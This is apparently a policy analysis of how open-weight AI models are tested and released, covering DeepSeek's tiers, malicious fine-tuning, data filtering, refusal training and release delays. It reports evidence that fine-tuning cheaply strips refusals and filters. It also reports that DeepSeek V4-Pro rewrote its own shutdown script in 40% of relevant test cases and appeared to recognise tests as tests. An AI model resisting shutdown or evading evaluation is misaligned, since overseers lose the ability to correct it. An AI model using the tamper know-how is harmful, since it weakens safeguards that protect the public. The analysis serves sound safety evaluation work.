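According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's own rule relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. That is understandable, because no one knows which test score would show that a model could help a beginner make a weapon, but it leaves the company a lot of room to interpret results optimistically.

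### A threshold that rises by itself

Suppose the developer withholds X, and four months later a competitor publishes an open model that scores 64 for cyberattacks and 50 for chemical and biological risks. X is now below the best open model in every area, so it falls into L1 and needs no red-line analysis or committee approval, even though X has not changed and is still too close to the red line after fine-tuning.

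When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model would probably have been in L2 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's rule, because it was ahead of earlier open models but behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot would therefore have needed strict safeguards, yet the model refused nothing in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. K3.1 Pro is now one of the models that set DeepSeek's threshold, so a DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at hacking would count as L1, even if it could sometimes take over a small company's network.

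Marginal risk is a good argument for a moving threshold, because withholding a model achieves little if a better one is already public. A fixed score would also lose its meaning as developers tuned their models to the test or people fixed the weaknesses that made a given level of hacking ability dangerous.

DeepSeek requires a comparison with its red lines only in tiers L2 and L3. If the best open model has already crossed a red line, every later model that is slightly less capable can pass without that comparison. DeepSeek could fix this with little extra work by doing a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its tier, because it would already have the results of the test without guardrails. It might still conclude that publication adds little risk, but it would then have to record that it was publishing a model beyond its own red line, and its committee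 would have to accept that.

### Errors near a boundary

Test scores vary by chance, which can put a model in the wrong tier when the tier depends on a small difference. Suppose that on a test of 100 tasks, the best open model has a true success rate of 50% and a new model 52%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the new model will score lower than the open model more than a third of the time and be placed in L1 when it belongs in L2. A careful developer should put a model in the higher tier whenever the difference is within the error of the test.

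A more systematic error occurs when a developer gives its own model few attempts and few tokens, which produces a low score and leads to a lower tier and a quicker release. A larger token budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon. Making testers independent of release managers helps, but only if the testers also have enough time and computing power.

The comparison with closed models can also err in the opposite direction. Providers' filters block many dangerous requests, so DeepSeek may measure a closed model at 50 when its real ability is 60. A DeepSeek model with a score of 55 would then appear to be in L3, although it belongs in L2. This error makes the rule stricter than intended. A government institute that can test closed models without their filters could supply better figures.

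DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin. It promises to record the margin but, according to ChinaTechNews, does not commit to publishing the full analysis. It has a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on how to get the most dangerous results out of a model would help attackers. It could still give the full analysis to an outside institute and publish the conclusion, the reference models and the allowance for error. DeepSeek has some experience with such arrangements. It commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the assessment in November.

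### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

A developer can estimate what attackers might do with a model's weights by trying it first. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) introduced "malicious fine-tuning", which means training a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, in this case biology and cybersecurity.

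For biology, the model could browse the web while it worked on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, it wrote and ran code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Both used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a high score more likely. This can increase a model's ability as well as stop it from refusing, so it is a much harder test than switching off the filters.

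Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained gpt-oss with other open and closed models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy. It also did not substantially advance what open models could already do, according to a summary of the conference version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

The study therefore gave OpenAI two reasons to publish. The first was that other open models already had similar abilities. The second was that if the retrained model was below o3, and o3 was below "High", then the retrained model was below "High" too. This limit was fixed, so a competitor publishing a more dangerous model would not have made it easier to meet. DeepSeek's L1 tier has no equivalent fixed limit.

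The term "worst case" overstates what the study showed. OpenAI had far more computing power and expertise than most criminals, so it probably got more out of gpt-oss than they could have in 2025. But the model will stay available while training methods improve and other people publish useful training data, so a later attacker may get more out of it than OpenAI did. The study also covered only two fields, so it provides no evidence about manipulation or loss of control.

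OpenAI sensibly did not release the retrained weights, so outsiders cannot examine them. But anyone with the resources can download gpt-oss and try to beat OpenAI's result. This check comes too late to affect the decision to release gpt-oss, but it could show other developers whether the method underestimates the danger.

Retraining a model to test what an attacker could do with it costs more when the model is larger. The bigger version of gpt-oss uses about 5 billion parameters for each token and Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion, so the same amount of training on K3 would take about twenty times as much computation. This cost also keeps some attackers from retraining K3, but a developer that could afford to train such a model can afford the test.

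Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe testing the model without guardrails but do not mention malicious fine-tuning. If DeepSeek leaves that out, its tests will measure what people can do with the model as downloaded and may miss what they could do after fine-tuning it. The policy allows DeepSeek to add such a test, and L3 would be the obvious place to require one.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

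The American company Thinking Machines used a fine-tuning study for Inkling, the open-weight model it launched in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains its approach, which depends on whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready.

Before publishing the weights, the company tests which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people could use it for them and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. It also considers whether defences are ready. Organisations may need time to repair their systems or learn to catch attacks in progress, and researchers may need to build better defensive tools. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough once those defences exist.

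The company acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Its answer is to widen access in stages and choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage.

The second question avoids one weakness of DeepSeek's rule. When a competitor publishes a better hacking model, the invented model X drops from L3 to L1, even though hospitals and small companies are no better protected. A developer who asks whether they are ready will still find that they are not. But Thinking Machines does not explain how to measure readiness or who decides when it is sufficient, so reasonable people could disagree about the same model. DeepSeek's tiers are easier to apply and check.

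Neither Inkling nor the smaller Inkling-Small was among the most capable models available, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It recognised that this was not enough, because a model with ordinary abilities could still make harm easier if people found it more convenient to use or adapt, or if it accepted images and sound. These concerns were real for Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that customers could fine-tune it from the first day through the company's own service, Tinker.

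Its staff ran three groups of tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and checked whether the model could apply its knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the model used tools. The third used text, images and audio in 17 languages, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one that looked similar. The harmless requests are useful because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones.

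Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and breaches of the rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model notices that someone is testing it |

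Thinking Machines found both models "in line with other open-weight models" in its internal tests, and after all three kinds of testing it concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. Using three kinds of testing is more thorough than running a single set of internal tests, and because the company named the testers, outsiders know whom to ask. But "in line with" is vague. It could describe a model slightly weaker than the best open model at hacking, which belongs in L1 under DeepSeek's policy, or one equal to it, which belongs in L2 and needs a red-line analysis.

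Inkling also shows why a developer has to test the finished model. In the final phase of Inkling's training, Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, which independent researchers had found unusually willing to answer questions about weapons. Training on another model's answers can pass on some of that model's behaviour. Only tests of Inkling itself could establish whether this happened.

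Thinking Machines announced in July that it would publish the smaller model's weights after testing. Testing before publication is better than testing afterwards, but announcing the release first puts pressure on the company to go through with it, because customers expect to get a model they have heard about.

### What a thin test looks like in a model card

The model card is often the only place where outsiders can learn what a developer tested. A typical vague entry might read, "The model underwent comprehensive safety evaluation before release." A reader cannot tell from this which risks the developer considered, how thorough the tests were, whether they were run on the published checkpoint, or what they found.

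A useful entry about hacking could be short. An invented example might read: "An outside group tested the final checkpoint in May without filters, giving it five attempts at each of 70 tasks. It scored 58%, compared with 50% for the best open model, and 66% after fine-tuning. The developer would not have published the weights if the score had been above 70%." These details would not help an attacker much, but another group could use them to repeat the test and check the result.

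Some models, such as Kimi K2.5, were released without even a brief statement about testing. AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3*, which covers the model released in December 2024, lists the developer's safety policies as "Unknown" and finds no public specification of how the model should behave.

A developer may test a model without publishing a report. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Digitimes gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing. It also cites experts who think Chinese companies keep such information private because the authorities worry about damaging market confidence. American companies have an incentive to publish risk reports because these can help them raise money. An unpublished test may improve the developer's decision, but it gives outsiders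 no reason to trust that decision.

The length of a safety section is also a poor guide to how much it discloses, because a long one can describe general principles and leave out the results. Similarly, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired its training data, even though the company's documents contain several sentences on the subject.

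DeepSeek's new policy would improve its model cards considerably. According to 程's list of requirements, each card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the areas of risk, summarise the results (including those of outside testers) and give the reasons for the release. The list omits the reference models, the testers' budget and the size of the safety margin, which an outsider would need to check the tier.

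Someone who has only the model card and any linked reports can judge the testing by looking for answers to these questions:

1. **Which checkpoint did the testers use?** It should be the one in the download, at the same numerical precision. If the developer trained the model further after the tests, it should have repeated the important ones.
2. **Did they switch off the filters?** Results from the hosted service are not enough.
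3. **Did anyone fine-tune the model to make it more dangerous?** For a model near the top of the open-weight field, leaving this out is a serious gap.
4. **Are there separate results for each area of risk?** An average can hide a dangerous ability, as it does for the invented model X.
5. **How hard did they try?** The report should give the number of attempts, the token budget and the tools.
6. **What did they compare the model with?** It should name the models and their dates, and include at least one limit that does not move when a competitor publishes something.
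7. **Who ran the tests, and when?** Outside testers are more convincing if they had access before publication and could publish their findings without the developer's approval.
8. **What result would have stopped the release?** A developer that decided this beforehand had less freedom to explain away a bad score.

A developer that answers the first two questions in its model card and gives results for each area shows that it tested the right thing. Without those answers, a company considering the model should assume that nobody has tested the weights for its purposes, and should run its own tests before connecting the model to anything important.

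## Which safeguards remain after publication

If tests of the bare weights reveal a dangerous ability, the developer can still try to make the model safer before publishing it. It can retrain the model on different data or train the finished model further, and the published weights will carry the effects of either. Companies that host a copy and anyone who builds an application on it can add filters and monitoring, but these protect only that copy.

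A safeguard published with the weights may not last, because users can fine-tune the model. Researchers measure how well it resists fine-tuning by doing it themselves and counting the steps, tokens or dollars needed to restore the unwanted behaviour or knowledge. A step is one update to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

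Language models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first phase, in which they learn to predict ordinary text. If the developer removes text on a dangerous subject beforehand, the weights should contain little knowledge of it for anyone to extract later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

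The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms drawn from texts related to biological threats. About 91% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then examined the rest and rejected those that looked dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents, including a lot of harmless science.

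Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological threats, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards came from later training.

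In money, 10,000 steps is very little. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this as the time for all four fine-tuning runs:

17 hours × 2 GPUs ÷ 4 runs = 8.5 GPU-hours per run

They round this up to 10 GPU-hours, which would cost $50 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, when the models still showed resistance. Kimi K3 uses about fifteen times as many parameters for each token, so the same amount of fine-tuning would cost roughly $750 at that rate, plus the expense of coordinating many more GPUs. Nobody has tested whether a filtered model of K3's size would need the same number of tokens.

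Finding suitable text is probably the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a research collection of 24,453 documents, which its creators chose as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The documents and accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. Someone who wanted real help with a weapon would need more dangerous texts and enough expertise to recognise good ones. The estimate of under $100 assumes that the attacker already has the texts. Filtering may therefore be a substantial obstacle to a beginner working alone but a much smaller one to a well-funded group with its own biologists.

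Maiwald and colleagues tested whether leaving data out of training works as a safeguard when that data is easy to get. They used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from sentences, and which biologists use to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and left out viral proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. But public databases contain the missing sequences, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. The cost at least tripled between the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The study measured how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins and did not estimate how much that skill would help someone cause harm.

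### Stronger filters, and what they miss

A harmless article can contain one dangerous passage, so a developer that filters whole documents must either keep the passage or lose the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

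The effect of both methods grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which addresses a common worry that a model has to understand a subject to know when to refuse.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the rejected text. Their model with about 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in their smallest model to 20 times in this one, though the method did some damage to performance in biology, a neighbouring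 subject. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, so an attacker with the right text would still need little compute for this fine-tuning.

The largest language model in these three studies has 6.9 billion parameters, and K3 has about 400 times as many. The trend with size may continue, but larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that slip through a filter could matter more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open question. It also notes that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found one version of filtering ineffective. Model cards rarely describe filters in enough detail to explain why one worked and another failed.

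Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as details of virology. It does little about toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, since neither requires specialist knowledge. Hacking is harder to filter because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair one. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for hacking as an open question. This gap is serious because the evidence of dangerous ability in the open models of 2026 is strongest for hacking.

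A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions about biological threats and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. This hardly matters for a fact that is easy to look up, because a person could read the page without a model. It is more worrying if a model can search hundreds of papers and combine their findings. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a filtered model may also search badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

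A developer has to decide whether to filter the pretraining data months before it knows how dangerous the model will be. If the filter fails, the developer may have to repeat pretraining, which is very expensive for a trillion-parameter model. Thinking Machines is interested in the method but calls it "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### Refusal training

After pretraining, developers normally teach a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the view that such training often works as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has, which would explain why a little further training can undo it.

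According to Casper and colleagues, refusal training and "unlearning", which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, have consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Many users would not have to remove the safeguards themselves, because other people have already published thousands of text models with them disabled.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, tuning each attack over 40 trials. To exclude attacks that simply broke the model, it counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. It then rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. These models are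 hundreds of times smaller than K3, and fine-tuning K3 takes far more hardware, but there is no good reason to think that K3's refusals are more resistant to tampering.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless examples of its own work may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Data filtering was more resistant to harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the missing knowledge did not return.

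Refusal training is still useful after publication because it affects everyone who uses the model unmodified, including customers of hosts that add no filters.

### Meta's extra training for Muse Spark Open

If Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's additional safety training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by only 1 point. Alexandr Wang of Meta had said that the company was preparing to publish the weights of 1.2. When Muse Spark Open came out, some observers thought the safety training had damaged it, because it did worse than the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had already released. Lambert thinks they compared it with the wrong model.

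This estimate depends on Lambert's guess about the starting point, though the guess fits Wang's statement. A loss of 1 point would remove one excuse for leaving such training out, because customers would hardly notice it. The estimate doesn't show how much protection the training gave. Until someone outside Meta has fine-tuned the model and counted the steps, the results for other models suggest treating its refusals as a barrier only to casual misuse.

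### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tested one approach, circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, so that it cannot answer coherently. Other methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights to withstand it.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped the model from using dangerous information supplied with the question, but it failed quickly under fine-tuning, even on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues got the best results overall by combining the two. No combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant documents.

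Inventors of tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands, or even tens of thousands, of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One likely reason is that inventors train and test a defence against a narrow set of attacks, while outsiders try others. Five of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested had been trained to resist tampering, and all five failed. A developer that wants to rely on tamper resistance in a release decision should therefore let an outside team attack the model first.

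| Safeguard | Largest model tested | What it withstood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and unlearning | various | Dozens of steps | Casper and colleagues |
| Training designed to resist tampering | various | Several hundred steps in outside tests | Casper and colleagues |
| Filtering of biology documents | 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | O'Brien and colleagues |
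| Filtering of medical text, with suppression | 1 billion parameters | 2.09 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion parameters (protein model) | Under $80 of computing | Maiwald and colleagues |

The rows are not a ranking, because the researchers used different standards for when a safeguard had failed. Glarou and Jaggi considered it to have failed once the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about biological threats, an ability that is probably harder to restore.

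Casper and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any of these safeguards. They aim to make the work burdensome enough to deter attackers, but are unsure whether even this is possible, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Their paper sets out 16 unsolved technical problems. Several concern basic science, such as whether a model can develop a dangerous ability from data that looks innocent. Others concern testing. There is no accepted set of attacks that a safeguard must withstand, and most research has studied fine-tuning and neglected other ways to alter a model.

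DeepSeek's new policy says that safeguards for its L2 models should preferably still work after the weights are published. On present evidence, data filtering is the best candidate for such a safeguard in biology, and there is no good candidate for hacking.

### Guardrails on the host's servers

A host's guardrails run on its own servers, so users cannot fine-tune them away. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the August version of V4-Pro with and without such guardrails. They reduced the share of relevant cases in which the model rewrote its shutdown script from 40% to 12%, a drop of about 70%. The remaining rate would still worry anyone who runs the model with access to important systems.

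DeepSeek paid for the assessment, at a fee agreed in advance, but had no say in the tests or conclusions, according to Concordia AI. A stronger reason for caution is that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests. It might have behaved better because it thought it was being assessed, or worse because it treated the exercise as a game, so the 40% is a weak guide to how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

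Concordia AI also attacked the model with deceptive prompts that it adapted during the attack. The model's safety scores, out of 100, fell by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area of risk. The guardrails raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biology. With them on, V4-Pro was at least as safe as comparable open models. The assessors worked through an API and did not alter the weights, so the results without guardrails describe the model as DeepSeek trained it.

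Other hosts may offer much less protection than the developer does. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in July, it did not use the developers' own services, and safeguards barely hindered the tests.

### What download sites and hosting companies can do

A download site such as Hugging Face can remove a model or restrict who gets the files. For example, researchers have to apply on Hugging Face for access to the collection of biology texts that O'Brien and colleagues used. Requiring an application to download a model would keep out some casual users and leave a record of who received a copy, but it would not stop an approved user from passing the files on.

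Casper and colleagues say that Hugging Face and similar download sites also struggle to reliably find models that break their rules, because there are so many models and new ones arrive all the time. A model's description may omit its purpose, and testing thousands of models would take a great deal of computing power, especially if the tests included fine-tuning. Researchers are developing methods to determine from the weights alone whether one model descends from another. A site could use these to find altered copies of a model it had already removed.

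Companies that run models for customers have more control, because requests pass through their servers. They can do nearly everything the original developer could, such as identifying customers, filtering answers and banning accounts. They can also replace a flawed checkpoint for all users at once. A host that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and test the resulting model before the customer uses it.

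Filtering by hosts matters most for the largest models, because most people use those through a host. But customers can choose among hosts, so if six of the seven that offered K3 on its first day filtered strictly, a determined user could go to the seventh. An attacker could also rent a bare server, whose owner knows who pays for it but would not normally see the requests sent to the model. Common rules for all hosts would therefore help more than strict rules at one, and a developer whose licence includes an acceptable use policy can use it to ask for some.

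A developer could stay more directly involved by publishing only part of the model and running the rest on its own servers. It could then monitor every user and cut off access. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a possible step before full publication. They warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and that sending data back and forth for every token slows the model down. Partial publication would also remove much of the reason for wanting open weights, since users could no longer run the model on their own.

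### Safeguards in the application

The last place for safeguards is the product built on the model. On its page for DeepSeek V4-Pro, NVIDIA tells customers to test the whole system with data from their own use before deploying it. Safeguards in the product can work well against accidents, because the people running it want to keep them on, but they do nothing against an attacker, who will build an application without them.

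An application can also limit what the model can do, whatever its weights contain. If a model sometimes rewrites the script meant to stop it, the operator can run the model under an account that has no permission to change the script and keep the off switch on another machine. These ordinary security measures don't depend on the model following instructions or on a filter recognising a dangerous request.

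Application builders can weaken the developer's safeguards too. Connecting a model to web search lets it find facts that the developer removed from its training data, so a builder who wants to keep that protection has to limit which sources the model can read. Fine-tuning on company data may make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that does either should repeat its safety tests on the finished product, even if the original model passed them.

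## Setting a release date and keeping it

Safeguards in published weights rarely last, so a developer has to do most of its safety work before publication. Outsiders can begin testing a model once the developer launches it as a hosted service. The release delay is the time between that launch and the publication of the weights. It ranged from nine days to about two months for the four models whose dates appear below.

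### Four ways to time a release

A developer can publish the weights on the day it launches the model, as Mistral did with its Mistral 3 family, according to eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* (2025). Customers can run the model themselves at once and don't have to trust a promise to release the weights later. But the developer is never the only seller, and defenders get the model on the same day as attackers. Outside tests can influence the decision to publish only if the developer gives testers private access before launch.

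With a stated delay, the developer launches the hosted service and announces when the weights will follow. During the delay it can keep revenue that would otherwise go to competing hosts:

revenue protected = days of delay × daily revenue from the model × share that would move to other hosts

Suppose a model earns $1 million a day and half of that would move elsewhere after publication. An 11-day delay protects $5.5 million, and a 60-day delay protects $30 million. This calculation somewhat overestimates the value of a long delay because it leaves out customers who won't pay for anything until they can run the model themselves.

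A staged release gives some people access before others. Thinking Machines lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as possible stages, and says the stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. Defenders probably gain most from this option, because a developer can switch off filters for a security company it has vetted. But the developer decides who counts as a defender, and is unlikely to include a small hospital.

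Finally, a developer can sell its best model as a closed service and open an older one. This protects the most revenue and gives the developer months of records from the hosted service, which may reveal kinds of misuse that its tests didn't cover. Users get a weaker model, and if competitors have already published better ones, the release adds little risk and little benefit.

A short delay gives defenders little extra time. AISI wrote in July 2026 that they had "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*), meaning the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones at hacking. Holding weights back for 11 days lengthens that window by 5% to 9%. A security company could use the extra days to write detection rules, but a hospital could not replace its old equipment in that time. The main safety benefit of a short delay is therefore testing, which helps only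 if a bad result could still stop the release.

### Kimi K3: eleven days and a partial test

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, "as promised", in Willison's words.

The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests, which they attributed to the way K3 was hosted. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models, which draw on more tasks of more kinds. AISI had planned to give K3 its usual, more thorough tests only after the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the release.

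Moonshot could have given the institutes a private copy of the weights on launch day. It was going to publish them 11 days later, so it had little left to protect, even if a Chinese company may hesitate to hand unpublished weights to the British and American governments.

The assessment came out four days before the deadline. It found K3 better at hacking than earlier open models but well behind the best closed ones. Publishing on that evidence was defensible if the comparison with closed models is the one that matters. If the result had been worse, Moonshot would have had four days to investigate it, decide what to do and tell customers who had already planned around the date.

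The public results for K3.1 Pro came later still, when AISI published its comparison with Claude Mythos 5 about a month after the weights came out. Defenders could use that finding, but it was too late for Moonshot to hold back the weights in response.

### Mistral Large 4: three more weeks of training

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October and promised the weights "by the end of the month". It published them on 29 October, two days before its deadline. Stanciuc's article and Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) are both dated that day.

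Mistral used its stated 23-day delay for a staged release, in which cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were to attack "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Testing this version comes closer to testing the bare weights than testing the ordinary hosted service would.

Mistral also kept training the model, as it had said it would, and published a different checkpoint from the one it had previewed. The table compares the two checkpoints, using figures from Mistral and Stanciuc.

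| Measure | Preview, 6 October | Published weights, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 28% | 41% |
| Coding Agent Index | 49.8% | 48% |
| Reproducing and patching real software flaws | 82% | 79% |
| Refusal of harmful hacking requests | 95% | 97% |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 52 billion |

The fall in the Coding Agent Index is odd, because Terminal-Bench is part of it and rose by 13 points. The preview's index score was the plain average of three tests:

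(61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3) ÷ 3 = 49.8

If the later score of 48 is the same kind of average, the three results add up to 144. Subtracting 41 for Terminal-Bench leaves 103 for the other two tests, down from 121.1 in the preview, so their scores would have fallen by an average of about 9 points. The extra training may have made the model worse at those tasks. The scoring may also have changed, because the firm Artificial Analysis ran the preview's tests privately, before its testing software was public.

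Further training does not change the number of parameters, so the counts probably differ because someone counted differently. The three-point drop in patching flaws could easily be due to chance.

How well the October test results apply to the published model therefore depends on what each test measured. Three weeks of reinforcement learning on coding is unlikely to have taught the model much virology, so the results of a biology knowledge test would probably still hold. The results of a hacking test might not, because models attack networks largely by typing commands into a terminal, and that was the skill that improved most. If testers had seen the model stall halfway through an attack in early October, they could not assume that the published version would stall at the same point.

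Mistral reports that the published model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. In the same comparison, Kimi K3 refused 94% and GLM-5.3 refused 87%, yet both attempted attacks when outside testers told them to. A high refusal rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse to carry out an attack.

A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the checkpoint when the delay begins and publishing later improvements as a new version, though customers then wait longer for the better model. If the developer wants to keep training, it can run the few most important tests on both checkpoints just before publication. If the new one does clearly better at something dangerous, the testers have to repeat the full programme, and the date has to move.

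### Qwen3.8 and Muse Spark Open

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. When the company previewed the model in July, it said only that the weights would come soon, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (于, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week. The weights came out late in the day on 12 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026).

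The dated promise was useful because a customer judging by Alibaba's record would not have expected these weights at all. Alibaba had published many Qwen models but had always kept the Max versions closed, as 腾讯科技 recounts in *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*.

However, the download and the hosted service differed slightly. Alibaba builds the hosted version on the published weights and adds features for business use. 于 describes the launch model as working with visual feedback and operating graphical interfaces, while Qwen's page on Hugging Face lists the download under text generation. The download may still handle images, but a customer who needs that should check first. On 2 September, three weeks after publishing the weights, Alibaba moved the hosted model to a new snapshot with further training for coding, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot*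 (2026). After that date, anyone who tried Qwen3.8-Max online was using a different model from the one in the August download.

On 15 October Meta published the weights of an older model under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, confirms Lambert's guess that this was a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had introduced the first Muse Spark in April, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark*, and version 1.2 in August. By the time it published the weights, it had also released version 1.3 and, a few days earlier, the stronger Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons.

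Muse Spark Open is closer to Meta's newer work than its age suggests, because it shares a base model with version 1.3. The two differ in their later training, and anyone with enough computing power and good data can try to improve the open model in the same way. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 entirely through such training. A developer that opens an older model to limit the risk should therefore consider how far skilled outsiders could improve it, as well as what it can do at release.

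Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says that a full evaluation report will be "available soon". Releasing the weights before the full report misses the best chance to catch a mistake, because Meta cannot recall the weights if an outside expert later finds an error in the report.

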